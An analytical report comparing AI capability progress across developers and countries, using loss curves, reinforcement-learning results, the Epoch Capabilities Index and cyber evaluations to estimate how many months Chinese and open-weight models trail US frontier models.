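DeepSeek also applied similar reinforcement learning, for more than 10,000 steps, to a much smaller base model from Alibaba with 32 billion parameters, which reached only 47.0% on the same competition. The gain from reinforcement learning evidently depends on the base model, so a developer with a weak one could copy a leader's reinforcement learning exactly and still see a smaller improvement.

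Other developers soon reported their own curves. Alibaba's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes a model already trained on worked examples, whose AIME 2024 score rose from 70.1% to 85.1% in only 170 steps. In France, Mistral raised its Medium 3 model from 26.8% to 73.6% on the same test with reinforcement learning alone, according to *Magistral* (2025). This 47-point gain compares with 55 points for R1-Zero. Mistral started from a model that was already post-trained, and it published its result five months after DeepSeek published the method. The result is good evidence that other developers can use the method successfully, but not that Mistral would have found it independently.

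AIME 2024 is a poor guide to how far reinforcement learning can go, because its problems and answers were public before any of this training took place and a score cannot go above 100%. Moonshot's K3 and K3.1 Pro are more informative. Moonshot released K3.1 Pro in October 2026, three months after K3. In its announcement on Kimi, the website for its models, Moonshot describes K3.1 Pro as a version of K3 with "substantially larger post-training compute".

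K3.1 Pro scored 312 points higher than K3 on GDPval-AA, Artificial Analysis's rating of performance on real work tasks. The rating is based on direct comparisons between two models' work, as a chess rating is based on games between two players. On the usual chess scale, a 312-point lead means winning about 86% of the time. At launch, K3 itself ranked above Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on GDPval-AA v2, according to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026).

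The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of compute. Moonshot also changed some of K3's attention layers, the parts of the network that relate each token to earlier ones. It rebuilt its reinforcement-learning software and trained the model jointly on hundreds of kinds of work, with new checks on the quality of the tasks. Any of these changes could have raised the score without extra compute. Moonshot reports that each addition of compute brought "stable, predictable returns", but it gives no figure for "substantially larger", so readers can't calculate the gain from each doubling of compute.

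The gain also varies with the test. On Moonshot's internal benchmark of long coding tasks, K3.1 Pro scored 61.2% and K3 scored 55.95%, so the extra training cut failures by about 12%. That is a solid improvement but looks much less dramatic than an 86% win rate. GDPval-AA builds on tasks that OpenAI published in 2025, and a developer that trains on similar office work should do especially well on it. Still, a company with far fewer chips than OpenAI achieved a substantial gain in three months by spending more on reinforcement learning, much as the leading American companies have done.

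### OpenAI's loss record

K3 and K3.1 Pro share a base model, so a record of pretraining loss would show little or no progress between them. The record Pachocki published for OpenAI in November 2026 has the same limitation, but it is the most detailed account so far of one company's pretraining progress. It covers 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's private code.

Huxiu's *OpenAI首席科学家称深度学习研究或于2027年前后出现「雪崩式」加速* (2026) gives a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.91 for GPT-4. It reports that OpenAI associates values below 0.8 with transformative abilities in mathematics and cybersecurity, and about 0.76 with a series of breakthroughs on open mathematical problems. These are small changes in perplexity, since a loss of 0.91 is like choosing among 2.5 equally likely tokens and a loss of 0.76 is like choosing among 2.1.

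Cotra and Denain calculated the sevenfold acceleration by fitting two straight lines to the record. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards. A drop of 0.15, roughly the difference between GPT-4 and the models with the mathematical breakthroughs, would take almost seven years at the earlier rate and less than one year at the later rate. The fit excludes an unreleased internal model that OpenAI also included in its chart.

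Mowshowitz points out that pretraining loss differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. GPT-4.5, which was unusually large, was an exception, with a loss similar to that of the much later GPT-5.5. In 2025, anyone judging OpenAI by pretraining loss alone would have missed the gains from reasoning models and concluded that the leading American developer had stopped making progress.

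Part of the bend in the curve might come from the way OpenAI measured loss. The company changed its tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If a new tokenizer divides the same code into fewer, longer tokens, each one is harder to predict, and the loss per token can stay flat even though the model has improved. If OpenAI's figures don't correct for this, they understate its progress before 2025 and exaggerate the later acceleration. But the tokenizer changed too early to explain the steep fall since GPT-5.3. OpenAI also acknowledges that the test sample is small. The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the curve's shape may be an artefact of the measurement, though Mowshowitz doubts this.

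Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, takes the record as confirmation that pretraining still brings gains, but would like to see the same plot with training compute on the horizontal axis. A plot by date doesn't show whether OpenAI used much more compute, which any company with the chips could copy, or found better methods, which followers would also need.

The acceleration in loss also has no clear counterpart in general capability, since the ECI did not break from its trend when OpenAI's loss did. In a short note of 5 December, described in Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR researchers suggest that this is because models differ in how well they use additional output tokens. Loss measures the prediction of one token at a time, whereas a reasoning model may write thousands before it answers.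 A model could therefore become much better at predicting single tokens without improving equally at using long outputs. METR presents this as a hypothesis, in a format that it reviews less thoroughly than its research reports.

### Whether developers elsewhere have accelerated too

Kaplan writes that AI companies rarely publish records like OpenAI's. He responded to OpenAI on 4 December by publishing Anthropic's curve, in which loss also falls over time. OpenAI and Anthropic appear to be the only major developers that have published such a curve so far, though a less noticed one may exist in Chinese. Google has as much reason to track its loss as they do, and Mowshowitz had urged it and other companies to follow OpenAI's example.

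The silence of Chinese and European developers is weak evidence that their pretraining has not accelerated. OpenAI was also silent for most of the period covered by the record. When it did release its figures, it accepted that this would inform competitors because it wanted common safety limits, under which companies would stop at an agreed loss until they could better understand and monitor their models. A developer outside that discussion has the same reason to keep its figures private and less reason to release them, so we would expect it to be silent whether its loss was falling quickly or slowly.

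A published record would be hard to interpret even if it showed no bend. To support the idea that OpenAI was working through a backlog, gw notes that the company's Greg Brockman described a model of around March 2026, code-named Spud, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. The curve bends at about that time. If the backlog accounts for most of the acceleration, a company that had scaled steadily would have a straighter curve without having made less progress. A young company may also have trained too few base models for anyone to fit a change of slope.

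Another possible explanation, which would matter more for concentration, is that AI models are now speeding up the research that produces better models. The company with the best internal models would then gain the most, and followers would fall behind even with a constant share of the world's chips. Huxiu reports that OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has contributed ideas to OpenAI's pretraining, and that the share of tasks lasting two to four hours that the company's agents completed on their own rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. But Moonshot also uses its models this way to some extent. According to Kimi (2026), an early version of K3 did most of the team's work on optimizing low-level GPU code late in the model's development.

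### Why the curves are hard to compare

These experiments leave little doubt that developers outside the United States can use more compute to build more capable models. DeepSeek predicted the loss of a large model from small ones, Moonshot's improvements held when compute increased fortyfold, and reinforcement learning raised the scores of models built in both China and France.

The published curves can't show whether a Chinese company gets as much from each unit of compute as an American one. Moonshot's target loss of 1.5 and OpenAI's 0.76 come from different texts and tokenizers. Computer code is usually more predictable than prose, so the lower loss doesn't necessarily mean a better model. K3's 2.5-fold efficiency gain is relative to K2, so it doesn't show how efficient either model is compared with GPT-5.

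Developers also have different goals. Moonshot found that doubling the number of attention heads, the parallel units that relate tokens to one another, would lower K2's loss by 0.5% to 1.2%. It decided against doubling them because that would have increased the computation needed to process very long texts by 83%. This may well be the right choice for a company with few chips and many users, but it makes the model look slightly less efficient in a comparison of training compute alone.

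Published results are also selective, because companies tend to write technical reports about training runs that worked, and failed attempts to scale mostly go unreported. If gw is right about OpenAI's backlog, the clearest public evidence of its failed attempts appeared only after it had succeeded. Some Chinese companies may now be where OpenAI was before it succeeded, and their published curves would not show it.

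A fair comparison would need losses on the same private text, plotted against training compute. To remove the effect of different tokenizers, one can divide the total loss by the length of the text in bytes instead of tokens, as DeepSeek did in 2024. Outsiders could run much of this test on some Chinese models without the developer's help. Moonshot, for example, released K2's base model along with the finished one. Outsiders can't do the same for the best models from the American companies OpenAI and Anthropic, which keep those base models private and do not publish their training compute.

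## How many months other countries' models are behind

Benchmark scores can show roughly which company is ahead, while published training curves can't, because each developer measures loss on its own text. By most estimates, the best Chinese models of 2026 reached a given level of general ability four to seven months after the first American model did. Estimates for individual models range from about five weeks to more than eight months, and much of that spread comes from how researchers convert scores into time. France's Mistral, the strongest European developer in Epoch AI's data, is more than a year behind.

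### How many tests become one scale

A benchmark can only distinguish between models if it is neither much too hard nor much too easy for them. Ho and colleagues point out that the earliest GPT models would get nothing right on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, while o1 and o3 would both get nearly everything right on WinoGrande, an older test of common sense. Tracking progress over several years therefore requires combining results from tests of different difficulty.

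Schools face a similar problem when students sit different exams. Item response theory, a method from educational testing, estimates the ability of the students and the difficulty of the questions together. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes the ECI as a combination of this theory and Bayesian modelling, which keeps track of how uncertain each estimate is. The original version by Ho and colleagues predicts a model's score on a benchmark with one formula:

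score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

- C is the model's capability.
- D is the benchmark's difficulty.
- α is the benchmark's slope, which sets how quickly scores rise as capability increases.

On an imaginary benchmark with a difficulty of 140 and a slope of 0.2, models with capabilities of 130, 140, 150 and 160 would score 12%, 50%, 88% and 98%. Ten more points of capability would raise the score by 38 percentage points in the middle of the range but by only ten near the top.

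The researchers start with the benchmark scores and use a computer to find the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce all the scores at once. Models with results on both an old benchmark and a new one link the two, so researchers can compare GPT-4 with a 2026 model even if they have no test in common. Epoch AI requires at least four benchmark results before it gives a model a capability score.

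The scores don't determine the scale's zero point or unit. For example, adding ten to every capability and every difficulty would leave all the predictions unchanged. Ho and colleagues therefore set WinoGrande's difficulty to zero and its slope to one, which gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet a capability of 1.81 and GPT-5 a capability of 2.65. The public index (ECI) sets these two models at 130 and 150, so the difference of 0.84 becomes 20 points, and one original unit equals about 24 ECI points. The frontier's rise of 0.55 units a year is then about 13 ECI points a year, close to the 14 that Epoch AI has measured since late 2024.

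According to Epoch AI, a ten-point gain should mean the same anywhere on the scale. However, scores change when Epoch AI adds data and refits the index. The same model, Moonshot's Kimi K2, scored 134.8 in the October 2025 data and 140.6 in the September 2026 data. That difference of nearly six points equals about five months of progress at the frontier, so comparing scores from different downloads is unsafe.

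The choice of benchmarks also affects the results. Ho and colleagues used each benchmark's average score because results for individual questions are often unavailable. As a result, splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would double its influence, even if every model's answers stayed the same. They also think their collection of benchmarks leans towards mathematics and reasoning.

### Whether one number can describe a model

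The formula assumes that each model has a single general ability. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that this is false, but the formula still predicts scores fairly well. For benchmarks with more than 40 scores, its predictions accounted for 81% of the variation between models on average.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* checked the assumption with principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of test scores that captures the most variation between models. The main component captured about half of the variation, and every benchmark had a positive weight in it, so models that did well on one test tended to do well on the others. A much weaker second component combined strength in agentic tasks (long tasks in which the model uses a computer) with weakness in vision and mathematics. The five models that fitted this profile best were all versions of Claude.

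The main component may reflect one underlying ability that improves everything, or many separate abilities that rise together because customers want all of them and developers pay to improve each one. Epoch AI's analyst takes the Claude pattern as slight evidence for separate abilities, because Anthropic's focus on coding did not make its models exceptional at mathematics.

If abilities are separate, a developer with less money could keep up on the skills it pays for and fall far behind on the rest. Kimi K3 shows this unevenness. The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code* reports that K3 ranked first in web-page coding but solved only about 39% of FrontierMath's hardest problems, while some models from OpenAI and Anthropic come close to 90%. The coding ranking is based on people's preferences, and Epoch AI leaves such ratings out of the ECI because the index requires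 scores between 0 and 1. K3's lag on the ECI therefore doesn't account for its first place in that ranking.

### Epoch AI's averages

Epoch AI has published three estimates of the average lag. They compare different groups of models and use different rules for deciding when a follower has caught up.

| Period | Follower and leader | The follower has caught up when | Average lag | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
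| January 2023 to October 2025 | Open-weight and closed models | the difference is not statistically significant | 3.5 months | 7 points |
| January 2023 to December 2025 | Chinese and American models | it is within one point | 7 months | not given |
| January to May 2026 | Open-weight and closed models | it wins in at least 5% of simulated refits | 4 months | 8 points |

Chinese models lagged by 4 to 14 months, according to Epoch AI. The lag was longest in May 2024, when DeepSeek-V2 roughly matched GPT-4, which was then 14 months old. By the end of 2025, no Chinese model had passed OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025.

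Chinese models were seven months behind and open-weight models only half as far, even though most leading Chinese models are open-weight. Part of the reason is that an American open-weight model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, matched the best closed model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in the summer of 2024. That closed the open-weight gap for a while, but not the Chinese one. The study of Chinese models also averaged over days, so the long wait for a match to GPT-4 counted heavily. Epoch AI's study of open-weight models averaged over score levels, so that wait counted less because it involved few levels. The open-weight estimate was also imprecise, with a 90% interval from 1.1 to 5.3 months.

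The estimated lag depends heavily on the rule for ties. For the 2026 estimate, Epoch AI repeatedly resampled its benchmark results and refitted the index to each sample. It counted an open-weight model as level with an older closed one if the open-weight model scored higher in at least 5% of these refits. This is generous, because a model that is probably worse can still count as level. When Epoch AI required the open-weight model's central score to be higher, the average lag rose from four months to six.

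Epoch AI's estimate is four months, while a gap of eight points equals nearly seven months at the frontier's average speed. The treatment of ties explains about two of the three months' difference, and the frontier's uneven steps can account for the rest. Both figures are valid. The four-month figure is how old a closed model has to be before an open one is statistically hard to tell apart from it. The seven-month figure is better for judging how long the follower would need, at the leaders' usual speed, to reach their current level.

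The lag and the gap in points barely changed between the two open-weight studies while the frontier kept rising, so open-weight models must have improved almost as fast as closed ones. We would expect this if scaling also works for labs behind the frontier, although distillation could produce the same pattern.

### The models of 2026

The averages end in May 2026, before the strongest Chinese models of the summer came out. In September, Epoch AI published scores for those models and a trend line for the frontier. The table uses them to give two rough calculations of each model's lag. The lag by matching is counted from the release of the first model with at least the same score, and the lag by trend from the date when the trend line reached that score.

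| Model | Country | Release in 2026 | ECI | First model to reach that score | Lag by matching (months) | Lag by trend (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | China | 16 July | 157.3 | GPT-5.4 Pro, March 2026 | 4.4 | 5.1 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | China | 2 August | 156.4 | GPT-5.4 Pro, March 2026 | 4.9 | 6.5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, August version | China | 13 August | 155.2 | GPT-5.3 Codex, February 2026 | 6.2 | 7.9 |
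| GLM-5.2 | China | 16 June | 152.0 | Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | 6.9 | 8.6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, April version | China | 24 April | 149.2 | GPT-5, August 2025 | 8.5 | 9.2 |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | France | 28 April | 142.5 | o1, December 2024 | 16.3 | 15.1 |
| Grok 4.6 | US | 12 August | 156.2 | GPT-5.3 Codex, February 2026 | 6.2 | 7.0 |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | US | 5 August | 155.2 | GPT-5.3 Codex, February 2026 | 5.9 | 7.6 |

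On this measure, xAI and Meta were as far behind the frontier as DeepSeek, and further behind than Moonshot and Alibaba. Being American and well funded was evidently not enough to close the gap. Mistral was much further behind, and the reasons may have little to do with why Chinese companies lag.

The data are too uncertain to justify the decimals. Epoch AI's 90% interval for K3's score runs from 154.7 to 159.7. Even if the American scores were exact, K3 would be seven months behind at the bottom of that interval and less than three months behind at the top.

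The estimated lag for the April version of DeepSeek V4 Pro depends on the rule used to compare scores. DeepSeek itself estimated that V4 trailed the frontier by three to six months. A strict comparison of ECI scores gives a lag of eight and a half months, because GPT-5, from the previous August, scored slightly higher. If scores within one point count as equal, the first better model is GPT-5 Pro, from October 2025, and the lag falls to six and a half months. The difference from GPT-5 Pro is probably not statistically significant either. If it were also disregarded, the first better model would be Gemini 3 Pro, from November, and the lag would be about five months. DeepSeek's estimate is therefore defensible, and so is CAISI's estimate of eight months, which came from its own tests.

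### Raschka's calculation

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, used another common scale instead of the ECI. This was the Progress Index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis, which keeps models from different years comparable. For each open-weight model, he measured the time between the first day a publicly available closed model scored at least as high and the day the open-weight model's weights became public.

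Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, a level Claude Fable 5.1 had reached on 1 September 2026. Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights on 4 November, so the lag at release was 64 days. By 3 December, when Raschka wrote, the lag had grown to 93 days because no stronger open-weight model had appeared. The lag at release measures how quickly Moonshot reached a known level, while the later figure also includes the 29 days since release.

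Neither figure reflects how far the frontier had moved in the meantime. On 3 December the best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368, 31 points above K3.1 Pro. We will not know whether the lag is still two or three months until an open-weight model reaches 368.

Raschka also calculated lags on the Progress Index for earlier releases: 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 and 95 for Kimi K3. Matching scores on the ECI instead puts R1 only 34 days behind, because it scored between the preview version of o1 and the full version released in December 2024. K3's lag is longer on the ECI, at 133 days, even though that calculation starts from the model's first release and Raschka's starts from the later publication of its weights, so neither index consistently favours Chinese models.

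Amazon's Ergo scored 323, the highest of any American open-weight model. Claude Fable 5 had reached that level 177 days before 3 December. China was therefore about three months ahead of the United States in models that anyone can download.

The lowest estimates of the gap come from rankings of newly released models. The Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap* cites Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, who wrote that K3 had overturned the conventional wisdom of a six-to-eight-month lag. Artificial Analysis had ranked K3 behind only Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Fable 5 was five weeks old at the time, so that ranking implies a five-week lag.

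Estimates of the lag are sensitive to small differences in score because several American models have similar scores. On the ECI, 1.3 more points would have put K3 above GPT-5.4 Pro and cut its lag from 133 days to 84. Five weeks, three months and four months are all reasonable estimates of K3's lag, but the evidence for the longer two is somewhat better because they come from scales built for comparisons over time.

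### The lag in hacking ability

Government testers have measured the lag in cyber capabilities specifically, without a general index. In July 2026, UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the best open-weight models four to seven months behind the leading closed models. For models released between January and September 2025, the institute had measured a lag of six to ten months.

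Both ends of the newer range come from Z.ai's GLM-5.2. On 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, it did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. UK AISI also ran simulated attacks on whole computer networks, which require a model to carry out dozens of steps in order. In these, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. The institute treats the network result as weaker evidence because the test used few networks. It also warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities from these tests.

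The improvement since 2025 may not last. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest advances in hacking ability that the institute had seen. GLM-5.2 had caught up with models from before those advances. Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2 but didn't match the new leaders. The joint *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that K3 reached step 17 of a 32-step network attack on average, compared with step 28.5 for the best American models and step 11 for GLM-5.2.

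UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 cited outside data that put the open-weight lag in general ability at four to eight months. That range is close to the ECI estimates for most of the Chinese models in the table.

### Why percentage gaps look small

News reports often express the gap as a percentage, following sources such as Bloomberg Intelligence and Stanford's AI Index. The AI Index's latest figure was 2.7%. Such percentages make the countries look almost equal, mainly because of how common scales work.

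On the ECI, Kimi K3's score was 3.2% below the best American score of September. That gap equals more than four months of progress, since the frontier advances 14 points a year, or about 9% of the leader's score. Even GPT-4, which is more than three years older, was only 22% below the same American score.

The percentage also depends on an arbitrary zero. If Epoch AI had fixed its two reference models at 30 and 50 instead of 130 and 150, every difference in points would be the same, but K3 would be 8% behind instead of 3.2%. Similarly, a day at 20°C (68°F) isn't twice as hot as a day at 10°C (50°F).

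Ratings based on head-to-head comparisons are no better. When Kimi K3 took first place in web-page coding, it had 1,679 points to Claude Fable 5's 1,631, a lead of 2.9%. If the ranking uses the usual chess rating scale, K3 would win about 57% of direct comparisons between the two.

Percentages of correct answers do have a real zero, but the gaps between them shrink near the top of a test. On the imaginary benchmark above, models with capabilities of 160 and 170 would score 98.2% and 99.8%, only 1.6 percentage points apart, though the weaker one would make about seven times as many mistakes. Changing the tests also changes the percentages. According to *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index*, the firm replaced benchmarks that had become too easy with harder business tasks, and the best model then scored only 51. The same five-point gap would be about a tenth of a top score of 51 but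 a sixteenth of a top score of 80.

When Epoch AI launched the ECI, a gain of five points roughly doubled a model's time horizon, the length of task it can complete at a given success rate. Task length is measured by how long a skilled person needs. If that relation between points and time horizon still holds, K3's gap of 3.2% means that the best American model could handle tasks about twice as long as K3 can.

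### Models that nobody outside has tested

All these estimates use models that outsiders can test. Companies usually finish a model some time before they release it, and if American and Chinese companies wait for different lengths of time, the public lag will be wrong. The lag between finished models is

T = P + A − F

where P is the public lag, A is how long the American company held back its model and F is how long the follower held back its own. With a public lag of four months, an American delay of three and a Chinese delay of one, the real lag would be six months. If both delays are equal, the public lag is correct.

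The measured lag depends on whether it is counted from a model's announcement or its release. OpenAI announced o3 on 20 December 2024 and released it on 16 April 2025. In the September 2026 data, the first Chinese model to score higher than o3 is Kimi K2.5, dated 27 January 2026. That is nine months after o3's release and 13 months after its announcement, although OpenAI may have improved o3 between those two dates.

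American labs may now be waiting longer to release their models. On 24 November 2026, Axios reported that Anthropic and OpenAI both had internal models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believed the strongest could be released safely. Staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. If the companies stopped releasing them, Chinese models would seem to catch up on every public index, even if the real lag stayed the same or grew.

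Much less public information exists about unreleased Chinese models. Moonshot publishes a model's weights soon after offering the model to users. For example, it offered Kimi K3 on 16 July and planned to release the weights by 27 July. These dates don't show how long Moonshot had the finished model before 16 July.

The known cases suggest that the public figures understate the American lead, as Epoch AI also suspects. But the Axios report includes no scores or completion dates for the internal models, so we can't use it to work out how many months to add.

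## Whether other countries' models make jumps of the same size

Chinese developers have made jumps about as large as the American ones, but they progressed clearly more slowly for more than a year between those jumps. In January 2025, DeepSeek's R1 scored 6.6 ECI points above the best earlier Chinese model. Four months before, OpenAI's o1-mini, one of the first two reasoning models, had beaten the best earlier American model by the same amount. From R1's release until March 2026, the best Chinese score rose by about 8 points a year, while the best American score rose by more than 13. In data through September, Kimi K3 then beat the Chinese trend by at least as much as any American model of 2026 had beaten the American trend.

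### Measuring a jump

The size of a jump depends on the trend it departs from. The usual method is to draw a straight line through the models that set earlier records, extend it to the new model's release date, and subtract the line's value from the model's score. Epoch AI tried eight kinds of curve and checked how well each predicted later scores. The best predictor was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for all others. On the day OpenAI released its first reasoning models, the reasoning line was 4.7 points above the other, which is almost nine months of progress at the earlier rate.

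When reasoning models have their own trend line, later ones hardly stand out. GPT-5.5 Pro, released in April 2026, scored only 1.6 points above that line, but it would be almost 19 points above the older line extended to the same date. Epoch AI also found that several accelerating curves fit nearly as well as the two lines, so the data don't establish exactly how fast we should expect progress to be.

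A single model can also change the estimated trend. scaling01 estimated that Anthropic's scores were rising by 18 points a year without Claude Mythos Preview and by 25 with it.

The comparison depends just as much on the start date. From the day before R1's release to 1 September 2026, the best Chinese score rose by 24.2 points and the best American score by 19.8. If the count starts one day later, when R1 was already out, the Chinese gain falls to 17.6 points, which is smaller than the American gain.

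### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. It considered the model's hacking ability too dangerous for general release, so it offered the model only to selected partners, who used it to find and fix flaws in important software. Anthropic also published scores on its own version of the ECI, which uses different benchmarks. By one of Anthropic's estimates, the trend in these scores steepened after Claude Opus 4.6, from 15.7 points a year to 67.4. That is 4.3 times the old pace, so the two months between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview brought as much progress as more than eight months at the old pace.

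This makes the jump look a little larger than it was. A developer that makes eight and a half months of progress in two months is six and a half months ahead of schedule. The steeper rate also depended almost entirely on one model. Anthropic later put Mythos Preview 5.8 points above its earlier trend, or about five months of progress. Claude Opus 4.7, released nine days after Mythos Preview, was only one point above the same line. The gain therefore seems to come from a new class of model, probably a much larger one. According to scaling01, Mythos is rumoured to have ten trillion parameters.

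The blog post *How good is Mythos?*, published a month after the announcement, compared Mythos Preview with every company's models, not only Anthropic's own. OpenAI had been ahead of Anthropic, so part of Anthropic's step was catching up. The post estimated from published benchmark results that Mythos Preview would score 160.4 on the public ECI, one month ahead of the industry's trend. A different choice of benchmarks raised the estimate to 161.5, or two months ahead. The uncertainty ranges ran from one month behind the trend to four and a half months ahead.

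Results on individual benchmarks varied widely. Mythos Preview was on the trend line for OSWorld, a test of using a computer, and slightly behind OpenAI's best model at finding obscure information on the web. It was three months ahead on SWE-bench Pro, a set of programming problems. It was ten months ahead on the older SWE-bench Verified, but that result is suspicious. OpenAI found that at least 16% of the older benchmark's problems were faulty, many because their tests reject correct solutions. Mythos Preview scored 93.9%, so it must have passed more than half of the faulty problems, which suggests it had memorized some answers.

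The biggest disagreement was about hacking. *How good is Mythos?* pooled the available cyber tests and put Mythos Preview less than one month ahead of the trend, with GPT-5.5 slightly further ahead. In June, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks into one index and put Mythos Preview seven months ahead, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months, and GPT-5.5 two to three months ahead.

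Epoch AI's estimate is the better one. Some of the early results, including Microsoft's, came from an unfinished version of Mythos Preview that was about as good as GPT-5.5. Other tests were too easy to separate the two models. On CyberGym, for example, Mythos Preview scored 83.1% and GPT-5.5 scored 81.8%, and Epoch AI suspects that scores can hardly go any higher. The finished Mythos Preview did far better on harder tests that were available by June, such as ExploitBench and ExploitGym.

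Most of these benchmarks measure exploit development, or turning a known flaw into a working attack. The evidence for a jump in *finding* flaws is weaker. In May, 21 large organizations reported 262% more serious vulnerabilities than their 2025 average, but Anthropic had also provided up to $100 million of free use to search for them. Older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same funding. In curl, a heavily checked data-transfer program, Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms.

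Mythos Preview was thus a large step for Anthropic and a large gain in one important skill, hacking, but it advanced the general capability of American models much less. A Chinese developer could match the general gain without matching the gain in hacking.

### The Chinese releases of 2026

The first big Chinese release that spring was DeepSeek V4 Pro, on 24 April. CAISI (2026) gave it 800 points, about 200 more than Kimi K2.5, which Moonshot had released three months earlier. A gain of 200 points roughly triples the odds of solving a task, so a model that solved half of a set of tasks would then solve about 76% of them.

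On CAISI's scale, the step from K2.5 to V4 Pro was at least as fast as American progress over the preceding months. CAISI judged V4 Pro to be about as capable as GPT-5, and gave 1,260 points to GPT-5.5, which came out eight and a half months after GPT-5. The American frontier had therefore risen by roughly 54 points a month, compared with about 70 a month from K2.5 to V4 Pro. On the ECI, however, V4 Pro scored only one point more than K2.5, over a period in which the American frontier would normally have risen by more than three.

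Z.ai's GLM-5.2 followed in June. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found its overall capability similar to GPT-5.2's, but CAISI had changed its list of tests since assessing V4 Pro. The new list left out abstract reasoning, where V4 Pro had scored 46% and GPT-5.5 79%. This makes it uncertain whether Chinese developers really advanced as far in less than two months as OpenAI did in the four months between GPT-5 and GPT-5.2. On the software, science and mathematics tests, GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro were within about two percentage points of each other. GLM-5.2's clearest gain was in hacking puzzles, of which it solved 39% and V4 Pro an estimated 32%.

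The table compares American and Chinese releases using Epoch AI's data of 1 September 2026. The last column shows how far each model scored above or below its country's trend. Each trend is a straight line through the reasoning models that set a national record before April 2026, starting with o1-mini for the United States and R1 for China. The American line rises by 13.5 points a year and the Chinese line by 8.2. Epoch AI has no score for Mythos Preview, so the table uses scaling01's estimate of 161.

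| Model | Country | Predecessor | Months between them | Gain (ECI points) | Distance from national trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, April | US | Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.0 | about 6 | about +2 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro, April | US | GPT-5.4 Pro | 1.6 | 3.2 | +2.3 |
| Claude Fable 5, June | US | Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.4 | 4.8 | +1.4 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, April | China | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 4.7 | 2.8 | −0.7 |
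| Qwen3.7-Max, May | China | Qwen 3.6 Max (preview) | 1.0 | 4.2 | +3.1 |
| GLM-5.2, June | China | GLM-5.1 | 2.3 | 1.2 | +0.9 |
| Kimi K3, July | China | Kimi K2.6 | 2.9 | 6.3 | +5.5 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max, August | China | Qwen3.7-Max | 2.5 | 2.9 | +4.2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, August version | China | DeepSeek V4 Pro, April version | 3.6 | 5.9 | +2.8 |

K3 made the largest jump in the table. Mythos Preview's figure may be too low, because scaling01 made the estimate before Epoch AI revised its index. The revision raised the scores of GPT-5.5 Pro and Fable 5 by more than two points each. A similar correction would put Mythos Preview between four and five points above the American trend, close to K3's distance from the Chinese trend.

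K3 is closer to the Chinese trend line if the line includes more recent models. With the April and May records included, K3 is 4.1 points above the line instead of 5.5. A line fitted to only the five Chinese records from January to May 2026 is steeper, and K3 is 2.0 points above it, which is within the margin of error. Chinese progress probably began to speed up before K3 appeared.

The size of a jump also depends on which earlier model it is measured from. Moonshot took less than three months to make K3's gain over K2.6, which would take more than five months at the American rate. K3's gain over Qwen3.7-Max, the best Chinese model at the time, was 3.8 points in two months, still faster than the American rate. Its gain over the original Kimi K2 was 16.7 points in a year, slightly more than the American frontier's usual 14.

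Within a month of K3's release, Alibaba and DeepSeek had also released models well above the old Chinese trend. The August version of V4 Pro gained almost as much over its predecessor as K3 had over its own.

These jumps followed a long period of slower Chinese progress. R1 was 2.6 points below the American trend when it came out, and by the end of March 2026 the best Chinese model was almost ten points below. Over those 14 months, Chinese developers made about 60% as much progress as American ones, which is what the lag formula predicts for a follower whose effective compute grows more slowly than the leader's. Chinese progress was faster over the next five months, and K3 reduced the gap to six points. The data end before the American models of that autumn and before K3.1 Pro, so they don't show whether the faster pace lasted.

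### The dispute over Kimi K3

Moonshot, which had only about 300 employees, surprised many observers when it released K3 on 16 July 2026. A week earlier, the research firm SemiAnalysis had called Chinese labs "simply too compute poor to truly reach the frontier", as quoted in The Decoder's *Just like Deepseek, China's Kimi K3*. According to Fortune (2026), analysts had not expected a Chinese model as powerful as Claude Fable 5 until early 2027.

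Moonshot published K3's results on 35 benchmarks. K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12. Scaling01 points out that 24 of the 35 tested vision or agentic work, and that none tested hacking or advanced mathematics. Moonshot acknowledged that K3 was weaker overall than Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

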